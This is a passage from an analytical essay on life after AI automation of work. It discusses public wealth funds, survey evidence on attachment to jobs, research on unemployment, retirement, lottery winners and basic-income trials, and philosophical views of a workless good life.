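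Public ownership also creates a danger, because a government with half the voting shares would control the AI companies. Drago and Laine oppose putting AI in the hands of any single actor, including a state, and Wilde feared much the same in 1891. The government could hold non-voting shares instead, but then citizens would again receive income from machines that somebody else controlled.

### Alaska's fund

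In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a public wealth fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend. By 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, or about $110,000 per resident.

The dividend that year was $1,000. The state withdraws about 5% of the fund's value each year, roughly $5,000 per resident, but spends most of it on public services. The constitution protects the fund's principal but lets politicians set the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget. Alaskans can't sell their share of the fund or borrow against it, so in practice the dividend is a transfer,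 though one funded by a large asset.

An AI fund would be harder to start than Alaska's. Alaska already owned the land under its largest oil field and only had to save part of the royalties. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a government would have to buy the shares, collect them as a tax, as Altman suggested in 2021, or demand them in return for something the companies need, such as public land or electricity.

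### How large a fund would have to be

Suppose AI companies are worth $10 trillion, a public fund holds half of their shares, and the fund pays out 4% of its value a year. The fund's $5 trillion would pay out $200 billion a year, or about $590 for each of 340 million Americans. A typical full-time worker earns a little more than $60,000 a year, so the payment would have to be about a hundred times as large to replace that wage. The table makes one term more generous at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

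| Change | Yearly payment per recipient |
|---|---|
| None: half the shares, 4% payout, everyone receives it | $590 |
| The fund owns all the shares | $1,180 |
| It pays out 8% | $2,350 |
| Only the 267 million adults receive it | $3,000 |
| The companies are worth $200 trillion | $60,000 |

The first three changes together raise the payment only about fivefold, even though they leave nothing for private investors and pay out so much that the fund might shrink. The rest of the increase depends on the companies becoming twenty times as valuable, which would make them worth roughly as much as everything American households own today. Even if the fund started early and its original half stake grew by 10% a year after payouts, it would pay each person only about $4,000 after twenty years (590 × 1.1²⁰).

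The size of the economy matters more than the terms of the fund. Paying $60,000 to all 340 million people would cost $20.4 trillion a year, nearly two-thirds of current American output. If output grew tenfold, which Barnett and colleagues call a very conservative estimate for full automation, the same payment would take about 6% of it. They calculate that tax revenue could then pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. That would cost about $40 trillion, an eighth of the larger output. American governments already collect about twice that share of output in tax.

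They assume that tax revenue grows as fast as output. Most federal revenue now comes from taxes on wages, which full automation would largely eliminate, so the government would first have to shift taxes to the owners of the machines. The bargaining-power argument is about whether people without jobs could make the government do this.

### What Americans want done with ownership

The most direct evidence on what the public wants comes from a Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans, which Bharat Ramamurti published in late 2025 in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Ramamurti, a former economic adviser in the Biden White House, favours sharing the gains widely. Respondents imagined a world in which robots and AI did almost all paid work. When asked who should own these systems, a plurality said that every citizen should own an equal share. Trump voters were somewhat keener on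 private ownership than Biden and Harris voters, but they also preferred broad sharing. Answers differed little by age.

Even more respondents wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. So some people would apparently leave the machines in private hands as long as they received some of the money, the arrangement Drago and Laine trust least. Respondents who favoured equal ownership were supporting a goal rather than a particular policy. A state fund, individual shares and outright nationalisation could all count as equal ownership, and respondents did not have to consider what would happen to the pension funds that already own shares in these companies.

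Americans also want today's AI companies to pay. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research found that 55% thought technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should bear the cost of the jobs it eliminated, while 24% would let them earn whatever the market allowed. The first answer combined two demands, so some people who chose it may have agreed with only one. Asked how to fund a programme to protect workers, 49% preferred taxing the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% preferred taxing fortunes above $50 million. The tax on companies was about as popular with Trump's supporters (50%) as with Harris's (47%).

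Many workers would like to get their share through their jobs. Common Dreams reported that in a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters for the campaign group Working Families Power, 79% supported rules to make companies share AI's productivity gains through better pay, better benefits and shorter hours. Such rules would only benefit people while they have an employer.

Respondents to the 12,000-person survey showed the same attachment to jobs even when they imagined machines doing almost all the work. Ramamurti reports that young people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of either group did. Overall, respondents also preferred a job guarantee (a public promise of paid work for anyone who wants it) to a universal basic income. An equal share of the machines would make people less dependent on the machines' owners,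 but most of these respondents also wanted a job.

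## What people say they would lose without a job

People who would want a job even if machines did almost all the work may distrust the payments that would replace their wages. They may also want the non-monetary benefits of work, such as purpose, company, status or a structured day. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda developed the best-known theory of these benefits from a study of an Austrian village during the Great Depression.

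### The unemployed of Marienthal

Marienthal, about twenty miles south-east of Vienna, depended on a single textile factory, which closed in 1929. When researchers arrived in late 1931, only one family in five had a member with regular work, and three-quarters lived on unemployment payments. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), the researchers gathered records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80 people, and meal records from 40 families.

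The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in 1933, reports that loans from the workers' library fell by 49% in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. The main Social Democratic newspaper lost 60% of its subscribers between 1927 and 1930, despite a discount for the unemployed. A lighter paper with the same politics lost only 27%, though it cost more than twice as much. Most of the clubs that kept their members or grew offered a financial benefit. The cycling club, for instance, helped with insurance, and the cremation society saved families from a sudden funeral bill.

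The factory had also been the centre of social life for many villagers. One woman told the researchers that her work there had been harder than what she did now, but that she "liked that sort of life" and had not been stuck in one place all the time.

Men and women seemed to experience unemployment differently. Jahoda and colleagues timed people on the main street from a hidden spot and found that men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. The women had lost their wages too, but running a household still filled their day, so the researchers concluded that they were unpaid rather than unemployed.

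Marienthal is a poor model of post-work abundance because its people were hungry as well as idle. When a dog disappeared, its owner no longer bothered to report the loss. Poorer families also coped worse. Families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had around 34 schillings a month per adult (counting each child as a fraction of an adult), while those in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25. People did not give up reading just to save money, since the library was free and the newspaper was cheap. But several villagers said they read less because worry about food and clothing made it hard to concentrate.

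### What Jahoda thought a job supplies

In the early 1980s Jahoda turned these observations into a general theory, the latent deprivation model. A job's manifest function, the one people have in mind when they take it, is to earn money. Jahoda argued that it also has five latent functions, which nobody intends but which people need for their mental health:

- **Time structure:** a job divides up the day, the week and the year.
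- **Social contact:** it brings people into regular contact with others outside their family.
- **Collective purpose:** it makes them useful to others as part of a shared effort.
- **Status:** it earns them some respect, and Jahoda thought almost any job earned more respect than unemployment.
- **Activity:** it gets people to do things, which Jahoda thought they would often fail to do without outside goals.

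Jahoda accepted that hobbies, religion and volunteering could supply some of these, but she claimed that only employment supplies all five regularly enough. If she was right, people who lost their jobs would be short of five things they need, even with a guaranteed income.

*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory by combining 106 studies, most of them from Australia, North America and western Europe. The first two columns of figures show, in standard deviations, how much more of each benefit employed people reported than two other groups did. The last column shows how strongly each benefit predicts mental health when the other five stay the same.

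| Benefit | Gap between employed and unemployed people | Gap between employed people and students, homemakers and retired people | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.20 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.05 |

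Unemployed people lacked all six benefits, as Jahoda predicted. Her theory fits less well with the finding that people who had no job and were not looking for one reported almost as much status as employed people, while unemployed people reported far less. So the loss of status seems to come much more from the stigma of being unemployed in a society that expects people to work than from having no job. That stigma might fade if hardly anyone had a job.

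The gaps in time structure and purpose are harder to explain away because they remain, though smaller, among people outside the labour market. That group varies widely, however. Homemakers did not differ significantly from employed people on any benefit, much like the women of Marienthal, whereas retired people lacked the latent functions almost as much as the unemployed. Paul and colleagues suggest that modern homemakers still benefit from jobs they expect to return to. Or homemakers may benefit from having necessary work to do, which post-work abundance might also take away.

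Money predicted mental health at least as well as any of the five latent functions, though Jahoda had expected modern welfare states to make money matter less. Money and the five functions together explained 19% of the differences in mental health between people. That figure may overstate their effect, because depression itself may make it harder to organise a day or keep up with friends.

### Four motives for working

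Julian Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, ran the largest recent survey on what people would lose if AI took their jobs. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports answers from 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, of whom 7,106 had jobs. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed them in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. The Indian respondents came from an online sample in which 77% had degrees, so they do not represent Indian workers in general.

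Jacobs asked workers how important eight aspects of a job were to them and sorted the answers into four motives. Transactional workers care most about pay and benefits. Intrinsic workers care most about purpose, learning and contributing to society. Community workers value belonging and meeting people, and status-driven workers value recognition.

About a third of workers (33%) were mainly intrinsic, 26% transactional, 23% community-minded and 17% status-driven. These shares hardly varied with income. Intrinsic workers, for example, made up 32% of the lowest-income third and 34% of the highest. The shares varied more between countries. Among Western workers, Americans were the most likely to work mainly for pay (38%) and Danes the least likely (19%), perhaps because Denmark has a more generous welfare state.

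Jacobs concludes that most people value their job mainly for reasons other than money, but this depends partly on how he handled ties. Of the 6,224 workers he classified, 2,000 gave their highest score to two or three motives at once. He assigned each of them to whichever of those motives fewer workers rated that highly. Pay got top marks most often, so a nurse who called pay, benefits, purpose, learning and contribution all "very important" would count as intrinsic. If every tie had involved pay and Jacobs had settled it in favour of pay, 58% of workers would have been transactional ((1,636 + 2,000) ÷ 6,224). The true figure is probably well below that, but the survey is stronger evidence that most people value other things as well as money than that they value other things more than money.

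### What it would take to make people leave

Jacobs then asked workers what replacement income, a guaranteed payment in place of their wage, would persuade them to leave their job. He first offered 60% of their current salary, with health care, pension and paid leave unchanged. If they refused, he raised the offer to 70%, then 80%, and so on up to 120%.

A slight majority would leave their jobs for 80% of their salary or less. About 65% would leave for 90% of their salary, and about 75% for all of it. Only another 5% would leave for 120%, and 20% refused every offer. The share who refused was 29% in India and between 16% and 18% in the other three countries. It was similar for low earners (21%) and high earners (22%).

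Jacobs's theory gives these percentages a meaning. A worker should accept a payment equal to the wage, plus the value of everything else the job provides, minus the value of what life without the job would provide:

payment needed = wage + (other benefits of the job − benefits of life without it)

Most people asked for less than their full wage to leave their job. Someone who expected to lose more than they gained by leaving, apart from the money, would have asked for more than their full wage. When Jacobs includes those who refused every offer, the median worker needed 80%. On a salary of $60,000, that worker would give up $12,000 a year to be free of the job. Savings on commuting and childcare would offset some of that, and the rest suggests that the median worker expects to gain more than they lose. The true median may be a little lower, because the offers rose in steps of ten points and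 this worker might have accepted something between 70% and 80%.

The next table compares the four groups. In a separate question, Jacobs asked what people would do if they lost their job and had a basic income. Respondents could choose several activities.

| Main motive | Median payment needed, as a share of salary | Would stay even at 120% | Would volunteer or care for family | Would do paid work or start a business |
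|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 90% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Community | 80% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Transactional | 80% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Status | 70% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

Intrinsic workers required the largest share of their salary to leave their jobs, as Jacobs expected, but even their median was below their full salary. After he adjusted for income, occupation, age and other differences, they required about 2 to 6 percentage points more of their salary than transactional workers, depending on how he treated those who refused every offer. That is roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year on a $60,000 salary.

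Status-driven workers wanted the least, contrary to his prediction. This may be because they would use the income to look for a better position or start a business, as more than half said they would. By contrast, 79% of transactional workers chose at least one form of leisure, and only 11% would look for another full-time job.

Among the fifth of respondents who refused every offer, some presumably love their work, and others may have expected promotions that a payment tied to their current salary would not match. Jacobs doubts that expected promotions explain much, because workers under 30, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least. Some people may also have doubted that the payments would last for the rest of their working life. Jacobs didn't ask whether people trusted the guarantee, so his figures don't show how many refused out of distrust rather than love of their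 work.

### Why workers who fear AI ask for less

About 37% of the workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years. The share was 40% in white-collar work and 29% in manual and service work. Workers who felt more threatened wanted a smaller payment to leave their jobs. With each standard deviation increase in perceived threat, the payment they wanted fell by about 2 percentage points among transactional workers, 3 among intrinsic workers and 4 among community workers.

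The simplest explanation is that a guaranteed income is a better deal for someone whose wage is at risk. Suppose a worker has 20 years left until retirement but expects AI to take her job after 15, with no other income afterwards. A guarantee of 75% of her salary for all 20 years would pay her as much in total as the job. The threat may further reduce the guarantee that people who value their colleagues or their purpose would accept, because they would expect to lose those too. That would explain why the fall was steeper among community and intrinsic workers.

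The same pattern could arise in other ways. Gloomy people may accept a low offer and also expect AI to take their job, without either belief causing the other. People in dull jobs may want to leave and rightly think that a machine could do the work. Someone who already wants to leave may also find it easier to believe that the job has no future. Jacobs questioned each person only once, so he can't tell whether the belief or the wish to leave came first, and adjusting for age or income does not remove differences in temperament. A better test would be to tell a randomly chosen half of workers that AI was likely to do their job, and then make everyone the same offers.

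Jacobs found that transactional workers were the most worried about AI's effects on society and the most likely to expect it to harm their country's politics. This suggests that losing meaning is not the main reason people dislike AI, since those who work for meaning would then be the most hostile to it. Loss of meaning may still matter for people who expect AI to harm them personally. Among workers who expected AI to hurt jobs in their own industry, pessimism about its political effects rose more steeply in the other three groups than among transactional workers.

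### A warmer answer to a different question

Other pollsters have found much stronger attachment to work when they ask how important it is instead of asking about its price. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* reports a survey of American adults, published in October 2026 by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Among workers, 70% called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 64% said the same of their personal identity. Of all adults surveyed, 65% agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI took some of the meaning out of their work.

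The 65% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The statement is conditional, so a person could agree with it while expecting AI to make work more interesting. It also describes people who still have jobs, though worse ones. Someone who dreads a meaningless job might be happy with no job and a good income. And if work has become less meaningful, people get less meaning from it almost by definition.

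The figures for workers measure attachment more directly, but they do not show whether people value their jobs for the meaning or the money. The highest figure was for the worker's role in the family, which 81% called extremely or very important. For many people that role is to pay the rent and feed the children, and a guaranteed income could do much of that. Respondents to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey also had reason to think about money, since 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent life.

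### How far to trust these answers

The Elon and Jacobs results are easier to reconcile if people were partly defending an ideal of work. In Jacobs's survey, 81% of respondents were satisfied with their job, yet about 75% would leave it if they still received the same money. A person can believe that work gives life purpose and still be glad to stop doing her own job. When asked about work in general, she may be thinking of jobs like teaching or nursing rather than her own daily tasks, such as answering email.

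Some people may also tell pollsters what they think a respectable person should say, since admitting that they would rather not work can sound lazy. Jacobs himself points out that people can claim to love their jobs without giving anything up, which suggests that fewer than a fifth would really refuse 120% of their salary. But a social norm can also be a good reason to want a job. As long as neighbours look down on unemployed people, people are right to fear that losing a job would mean losing status.

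The best-supported objection is that many people answer as though losing the job meant losing the income. Pollsters rarely tell people that they would keep their pay, and some ask about both losses in one question. In April 2026, Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked registered voters what people should do to earn a living and feel they have a purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Of the nearly 1,000 who answered in their own words, many named other jobs, such as caring for people or skilled trades, and only some questioned whether people should have to earn their income at all. When Jacobs promised people their pay, about three-quarters were willing to leave their jobs.

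His offer still differs from post-work abundance because respondents imagined leaving a job while everyone else kept theirs, in an economy with other jobs to move to. Between 39% and 55% of each group planned to do paid work or start a business, which might be impossible if machines did nearly everything better and more cheaply. Some who accepted the offer were therefore choosing a different job, or the freedom to look for one, over the job they had.

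However, being the only one to leave work may be worse than leaving when everyone else does. The American car workers who disliked having a Tuesday off in the late 1970s did so partly because their friends were still at the plant. They might have enjoyed the day more if their friends had been off too. Jacobs's respondents also gave up nothing by choosing, whereas lottery winners and retired people have actually made the decision.

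## How people fare when they do not work

In Ramamurti's survey, 67% of Americans said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Many people already live without paid work, or could afford to, and researchers have measured how they fare. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. The reviewers all work at Google DeepMind, which gives them a reason to want reassuring results, though the results they report are mixed. They chose the studies by judgement, so another team might have chosen different ones.

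The findings depend on whether researchers measure people's mood from hour to hour, their satisfaction with life as a whole, or their sense of purpose. Losing a job can damage one of these without affecting another.

### Losing a job

Unemployed people are less healthy and less happy than employed people, but illness and depression can also cause people to lose their jobs. Studies of plant closures largely avoid this problem, because healthy and sick workers lose their jobs alike. In Denmark, the economists Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen found that workers who lost their jobs this way had a 79% higher risk of death in that year and an 11% higher risk even 20 years later, according to Chan and colleagues. If two in every 1,000 such workers would normally die in a year, a 79% increase means between one and two extra deaths per 1,000. Suicide attempts and hospital treatment for mental illness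 and alcohol-related disease also became more common.

Denmark has a generous welfare state, so destitution can hardly explain all of this. Money still matters a great deal. In the recession after 2008, plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe, presumably because governments there already protected people who lost their jobs. The two continents also differ in their attitudes to work, so comparisons within the United States are better evidence of the effect of money. Unemployment increased suicides less in states that paid more generous benefits.

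Daily mood holds up much better than health or life satisfaction. Andreas Knabe and colleagues found in 2010 that long-term unemployed Germans felt about as good over a whole day as employed Germans, although they felt sadder than employed people when doing the same thing. This is possible because employed people spend much of their day working, which they enjoy less than leisure. Suppose an employed woman spends eight waking hours at work, which she rates at 5 out of 10, and eight at leisure, which she rates at 8. Her average is 6.5, the same as that of an unemployed neighbour who has leisure all day but rates it at only 6.5. Yet when asked to judge their lives as a whole, the unemployed people in the study were much less satisfied than those with jobs.

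### Retiring from unemployment

People without work could have decent days and still judge their lives poorly if that judgment depends on what other people expect. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) tested this idea in *Changing Identity*, using survey data from 1984 to 2009 to follow Germans into retirement. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied with life as before, while those who retired from long-term unemployment became substantially more satisfied, although they had no more free time and their income hardly changed.

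When unemployed people retired, their happiness rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice the gain newlyweds report, according to journalist Catherine Rampell's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* explains that this returned them to their level of happiness before their last spell of unemployment.

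Hetschko and colleagues use a model in which a person's wellbeing has two parts. One comes from goods, services and free time. The other, identity utility, comes from living up to what society expects of people in one's category. If I stands for identity utility, the model assumes:

I(working age, employed) > I(working age, not employed)

I(retirement age, not employed) = I(working age, employed)

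When an unemployed person retires, their days stay the same and only their category changes, from working age to retirement age. Nobody expects a retired person to have a job, so their identity utility rises. Consistent with this account, the gain was larger for men, who probably face more pressure to have a job, and for people who had no say in when they retired. The second result also makes it unlikely that people simply retired when life was improving anyway. Another team found that depression fell by 23% when Europeans passed the early retirement age in their country, without a significant rise in government payments or social activity.

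But retirement also brings security, which the model leaves out. An unemployed person has to look for work, satisfy a benefit office and worry about next year. A pension may be no larger than unemployment benefit, but it lasts for life. Earlier work by Knabe and a colleague suggests that security matters, since past unemployment seems to make people unhappy mainly through fear of losing their job again. The German results probably reflect both the respectability of retirement and relief from these pressures.

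If joblessness hurts largely because people lose respectability, it should hurt less as it becomes more common. British data support this, since unemployment does less psychological harm to people when their partner or many of their neighbours are also out of work. But the Danish deaths after plant closures were more common where local unemployment was high. High unemployment may reduce the shame of being out of work while making it harder to find another job.

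### Choosing to stop

Retirees are the largest group of people who live without jobs, and most of them do well. In large American surveys, more than 90% are satisfied with their lives. When the psychologist Mo Wang tracked people through retirement, about 70% showed little change in wellbeing, 25% dipped and then recovered, and 5% improved steadily, often after leaving an unpleasant job. Wang found no group with a lasting decline, but the samples included only people who lived for roughly eight years or more after retiring, so they left out some of those in the worst health.

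Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they had to stop working because of illness, a layoff or a relative who needed care. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired willingly, even after researchers adjust for health, income and type of job. The adjustment can't be perfect, because the illness or layoff that ends a career would itself make most people unhappy.

Mothers show a similar pattern. In one American study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted. They did worse than mothers who would have preferred to be at home but worked because they needed the money.

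Chan and colleagues conclude that choice matters more than whether a person works. The German pension results complicate this, because the unemployed people with the least control over their retirement gained the most from it. They had not chosen to stop working, but they ended up in a position that they and others found acceptable. People may suffer when they want a job and don't have one, whatever the reason. That would be a more hopeful finding for a society in which people lost their jobs to machines without choosing to, though they would still have to stop wanting jobs.

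Retirement has drawbacks that may not show up in surveys of satisfaction. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different pension ages and found that early retirement led to a significant loss of memory and other mental abilities. Later studies in Britain and the United States supported this result. Retired people also score slightly lower on purpose in life. But people who left poorly paid or physically demanding jobs often gained a sense of purpose, according to a study that used eligibility for the American state pension to isolate the effect of retiring.

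Even a little volunteering seems to replace some of what a job provides. Older people who volunteer for an hour a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied than those who don't, and more than two hours adds little. They benefit more if they feel appreciated. Much of this evidence is only correlational, and healthy, cheerful people find it easier to volunteer. But if one or two hours a week does help, that would suggest people could get much of what they need from far less than a forty-hour week.

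### Lottery winners who keep working

In several American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working, though they could afford to stop. This seems to contradict Jacobs's survey, in which about three-quarters of workers said they would leave their jobs if they could keep their full salary.

But the two choices differ financially. Jacobs offered a payment only to people who left, so they lost no money by leaving. A lottery winner keeps the prize either way and gives up a wage by resigning. The average Swedish prize was just under $400,000, which would provide about $16,000 a year at a 4% return. Many winners presumably still needed their wages, so their decision to stay is weaker evidence of a love of work than Chan and colleagues suggest.

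That explanation doesn't work as well for the richest American winners. In one study the average prize was $7.2 million, and those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, enough for more than $200,000 a year. If 15% left, their average prize was about $18.5 million ((7.2 − 0.85 × 5.2) ÷ 0.15). A few enormous jackpots could account for much of the gap, but the gap still suggests that more winners would stop working if the prizes were larger.

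Lottery winners were more likely to keep their jobs if they found them rewarding or saw work as central to who they were. Many used the money to work less. Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time or cut their hours. American unions sought similar time off when they bargained for holidays. Over a lifetime, winners spend about 11% of their winnings on extra leisure.

### Living on a spouse's or a state's money

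A spouse with no income of her own may live comfortably and still be unable to leave. Women with jobs are more likely than women without them to end an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to end a happy one. When women divorce after 50, their standard of living falls by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men, partly because many of these women gave up years of earnings to raise children. Married men who depend entirely on their wives' income are more distressed than those whose wives earn about as much as they do.

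A financially dependent spouse illustrates, on a small scale, the worry that people without jobs have no bargaining power. Surveys taken while the marriage is going well would not detect the problem, and neither would a survey of citizens who were content with a generous government.

Gulf citizens depend on their governments in this way, but most of them receive the money as wages. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Public employees in Arab countries are happier than private ones, and many young Gulf citizens prefer to wait for a government job rather than take a private one. Government jobs pay better, are more secure and involve less work, so the comparison mainly shows that people like good jobs, not whether they would be equally happy receiving the same money without working.

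After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities. When people objected, the authorities often responded with repression.

American work programmes provide better evidence that a public job can do lasting good. Young men who served in the Civilian Conservation Corps, which planted trees and built parks during the Depression, lived about a year longer as a result and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. The programme made no immediate difference to their wages or employment. But these men went on to ordinary jobs, so the programme worked partly by preparing them for a labour market that would not exist under post-work abundance.

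### What the basic-income trials found

Chan and colleagues left basic-income trials out of their review because most participants work, so the trials are better evidence about having a secure income than about life without a job. The table compares three large trials.

| | United States | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1,000 for three years | €1,200 for three years | €560 for two years |
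| Recipients | 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 with low incomes | 107 adults aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on below-average incomes | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 |
| Effect on work | 1.4 fewer hours a week; employment 3.9 points lower | About 1.3 fewer hours a week; same employment rate | 6 more days of work in a year |
| Effect on wellbeing | Higher in the first year only | Life satisfaction up 0.43 standard deviations; purpose in life up 0.25 | Use of psychiatric drugs down 8% to 11% |

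OpenResearch, a research group that Sam Altman helped fund, ran the American trial. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a control group of 2,000 people who received $50 a month. Pathways to Work, a federal database of such studies, records that 58% of participants had a job at the start and 57% were parents. The guaranteed income raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

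Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, and they did not find better jobs. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* mentions Maggie, a single mother of eight with two jobs. The average time gained would almost let her watch one film a week. Vivalt sees no reason to judge people for choosing leisure. The payments also made recipients consider work more important, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. A separate OpenResearch analysis found the clearest reduction in working hours among single parents, who worked 2.8 fewer hours a week.

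Most of the average fall of 1.4 hours came from a few people who had no job at all, rather than from everyone working slightly less. If 3.9% of recipients each gave up a forty-hour week, the average would fall by about 1.6 hours. So at a typical moment only around 39 of the 1,000 recipients were out of work because of the money, and any change in their sense of purpose would barely show in an average for the whole group.

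German recipients reduced their hours by almost the same amount but benefited far more. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler et al., 2025) found improvements in life satisfaction, mental health and purpose throughout the three years. Recipients spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, slept longer and felt more in control of their lives. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann et al., 2025) used employers' records and found no change in the employment rate. It ruled out a fall of more than five percentage points, or about five people.

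Since the two groups cut their hours about equally, the amount of work can't explain why only the Germans had lasting gains. Bohmann and colleagues point out that their recipients lived alone and controlled all the money, while the average American household in the trial had three members. Divided equally, $1,000 comes to about $333 each. Germany's health insurance and welfare system may also have left people freer to use the money as they wished. But the American recipients were poorer, so each dollar should have helped them more.

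The German finding on purpose is the most relevant to the fear that free money makes life empty, but it is less certain than the others. Purpose rose by 0.12 standard deviations among recipients and fell by 0.13 in the control group, so about half the effect is a decline among people who received nothing. Around two million people had applied, and some in the control group may have been disappointed not to be chosen. The researchers think this disappointment is unlikely to explain their results. The effect on purpose is also only weakly significant unless they adjust for initial differences between the groups.

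Most of the German improvement outlasted the payments. According to the paper, an average of 91% remained across the two later surveys, six and 18 months after the last payment. WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), a statement from one researcher's university, gives a figure of about 80%. Better habits may be part of the reason, but recipients had also saved about a third of the money, or €14,400 over three years, so many were still more secure than the control group.

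The Finnish government randomly chose 2,000 people on unemployment benefits to receive a basic income. According to Kela's *Basic income experiment* (2020), nobody could refuse, so the sample was not skewed towards enthusiastic volunteers. *Health effects of cash transfers* (Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho, 2025) used prescription records instead of asking people how they felt, and found the fall in psychiatric drug use shown in the table. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* reports that the improvement in mental health largely disappeared after the payments stopped.

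The Finnish trial was hardly a test of unconditional income, however, because most recipients also kept claiming unemployment benefits, which carried the usual duties. Hämäläinen and colleagues therefore credit the extra money rather than the lack of conditions. Recipients who found a job could keep the €560, yet *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found no significant change in days worked during the first year. The six extra days came in a later period, when the government had also tightened the rules for benefits in ways that affected the two groups differently.

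Finnish recipients also described themselves as happier, less lonely and more confident about the future. Only 31% of them answered the phone survey, compared with 20% of the control group, so happier recipients may have been more likely to respond. Researchers interviewed 81 recipients, some of whom had taken up voluntary work or cared for relatives. *Results of the basic income experiment* (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, 2020) reports that the payment seemed to make active people more active but did not solve the problems of people already in difficulty. *Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health* (Hiilamo and Oberndorfer, 2025), however, found similar mental health benefits for different groups.

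Together, the trials weaken the claim in Chan and colleagues' review that cash alone is "highly insufficient" for wellbeing. Cash alone did a great deal of good in Germany, but nearly all the recipients kept working, and Bohmann and colleagues suspect that this helped.

### Why none of these groups lives in a post-work society

All these people, like Jacobs's respondents, lived in an economy that still had jobs. A lottery winner who gets bored can go back to work. People in the trials knew that the money would stop after two or three years, so they had good reason not to resign.

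Retirees are the most encouraging example of life without work, but they may also be the most misleading, because most have decades of work behind them and other people regard their pension as earned. Hetschko and colleagues found that a long spell of unemployment just before retirement did not reduce people's satisfaction afterwards, so a career apparently doesn't have to end well for retirement to be satisfying. But someone who was 20 when the last jobs disappeared would have no career to look back on, and would need to fill 60 years instead of 20.

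Many retired people, like homemakers, still have necessary work to do, such as driving a neighbour to hospital. When older volunteers say that it helps to feel appreciated, they are describing help that others needed, and machines might take over that work too.

### Danaher and Bostrom on a good life without work

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of jobs. He argues that paid work is bad for most people because of how labour markets work. He says employers have too much control over workers' lives, pay is unfair and insecure, and work reduces free time. One person may find a better job, but that does not fix the system for everyone else.

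Danaher is more worried about automation outside work. If machines also make scientific discoveries and solve moral and political problems, people can no longer achieve much that changes the world. He considers merging humans with machines so that humans can keep up, but prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people pursue low-stakes goals, as in games. He borrows from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. People have kept playing chess for decades after computers surpassed them, and they still gain real skill and friendships from it.

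Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy and thinks a culture that taught people to use leisure well could cope with it. In deep redundancy, technology takes away the practical reason for nearly all effort. People would not need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brains, and a robot might be better than a parent at looking after the baby.

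Bostrom thinks a life without work could still be very good. It could contain great pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as climbers do when they refuse to take a helicopter to the summit. Some purposes would survive because they depend on other people. For example, a friend may want a song that you wrote yourself, and a machine could not meet that wish by writing a better one.

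The evidence supports part of Danaher's case against work. Unemployed Germans have days as pleasant as those of employed people, and people often gain a sense of purpose when they retire from hard, poorly paid jobs. But the Danish deaths show that losing a job can still be much worse than keeping it. Danaher could reply that this harm comes from a society that expects people to work. His best evidence is the unemployed people who became happier when they retired.

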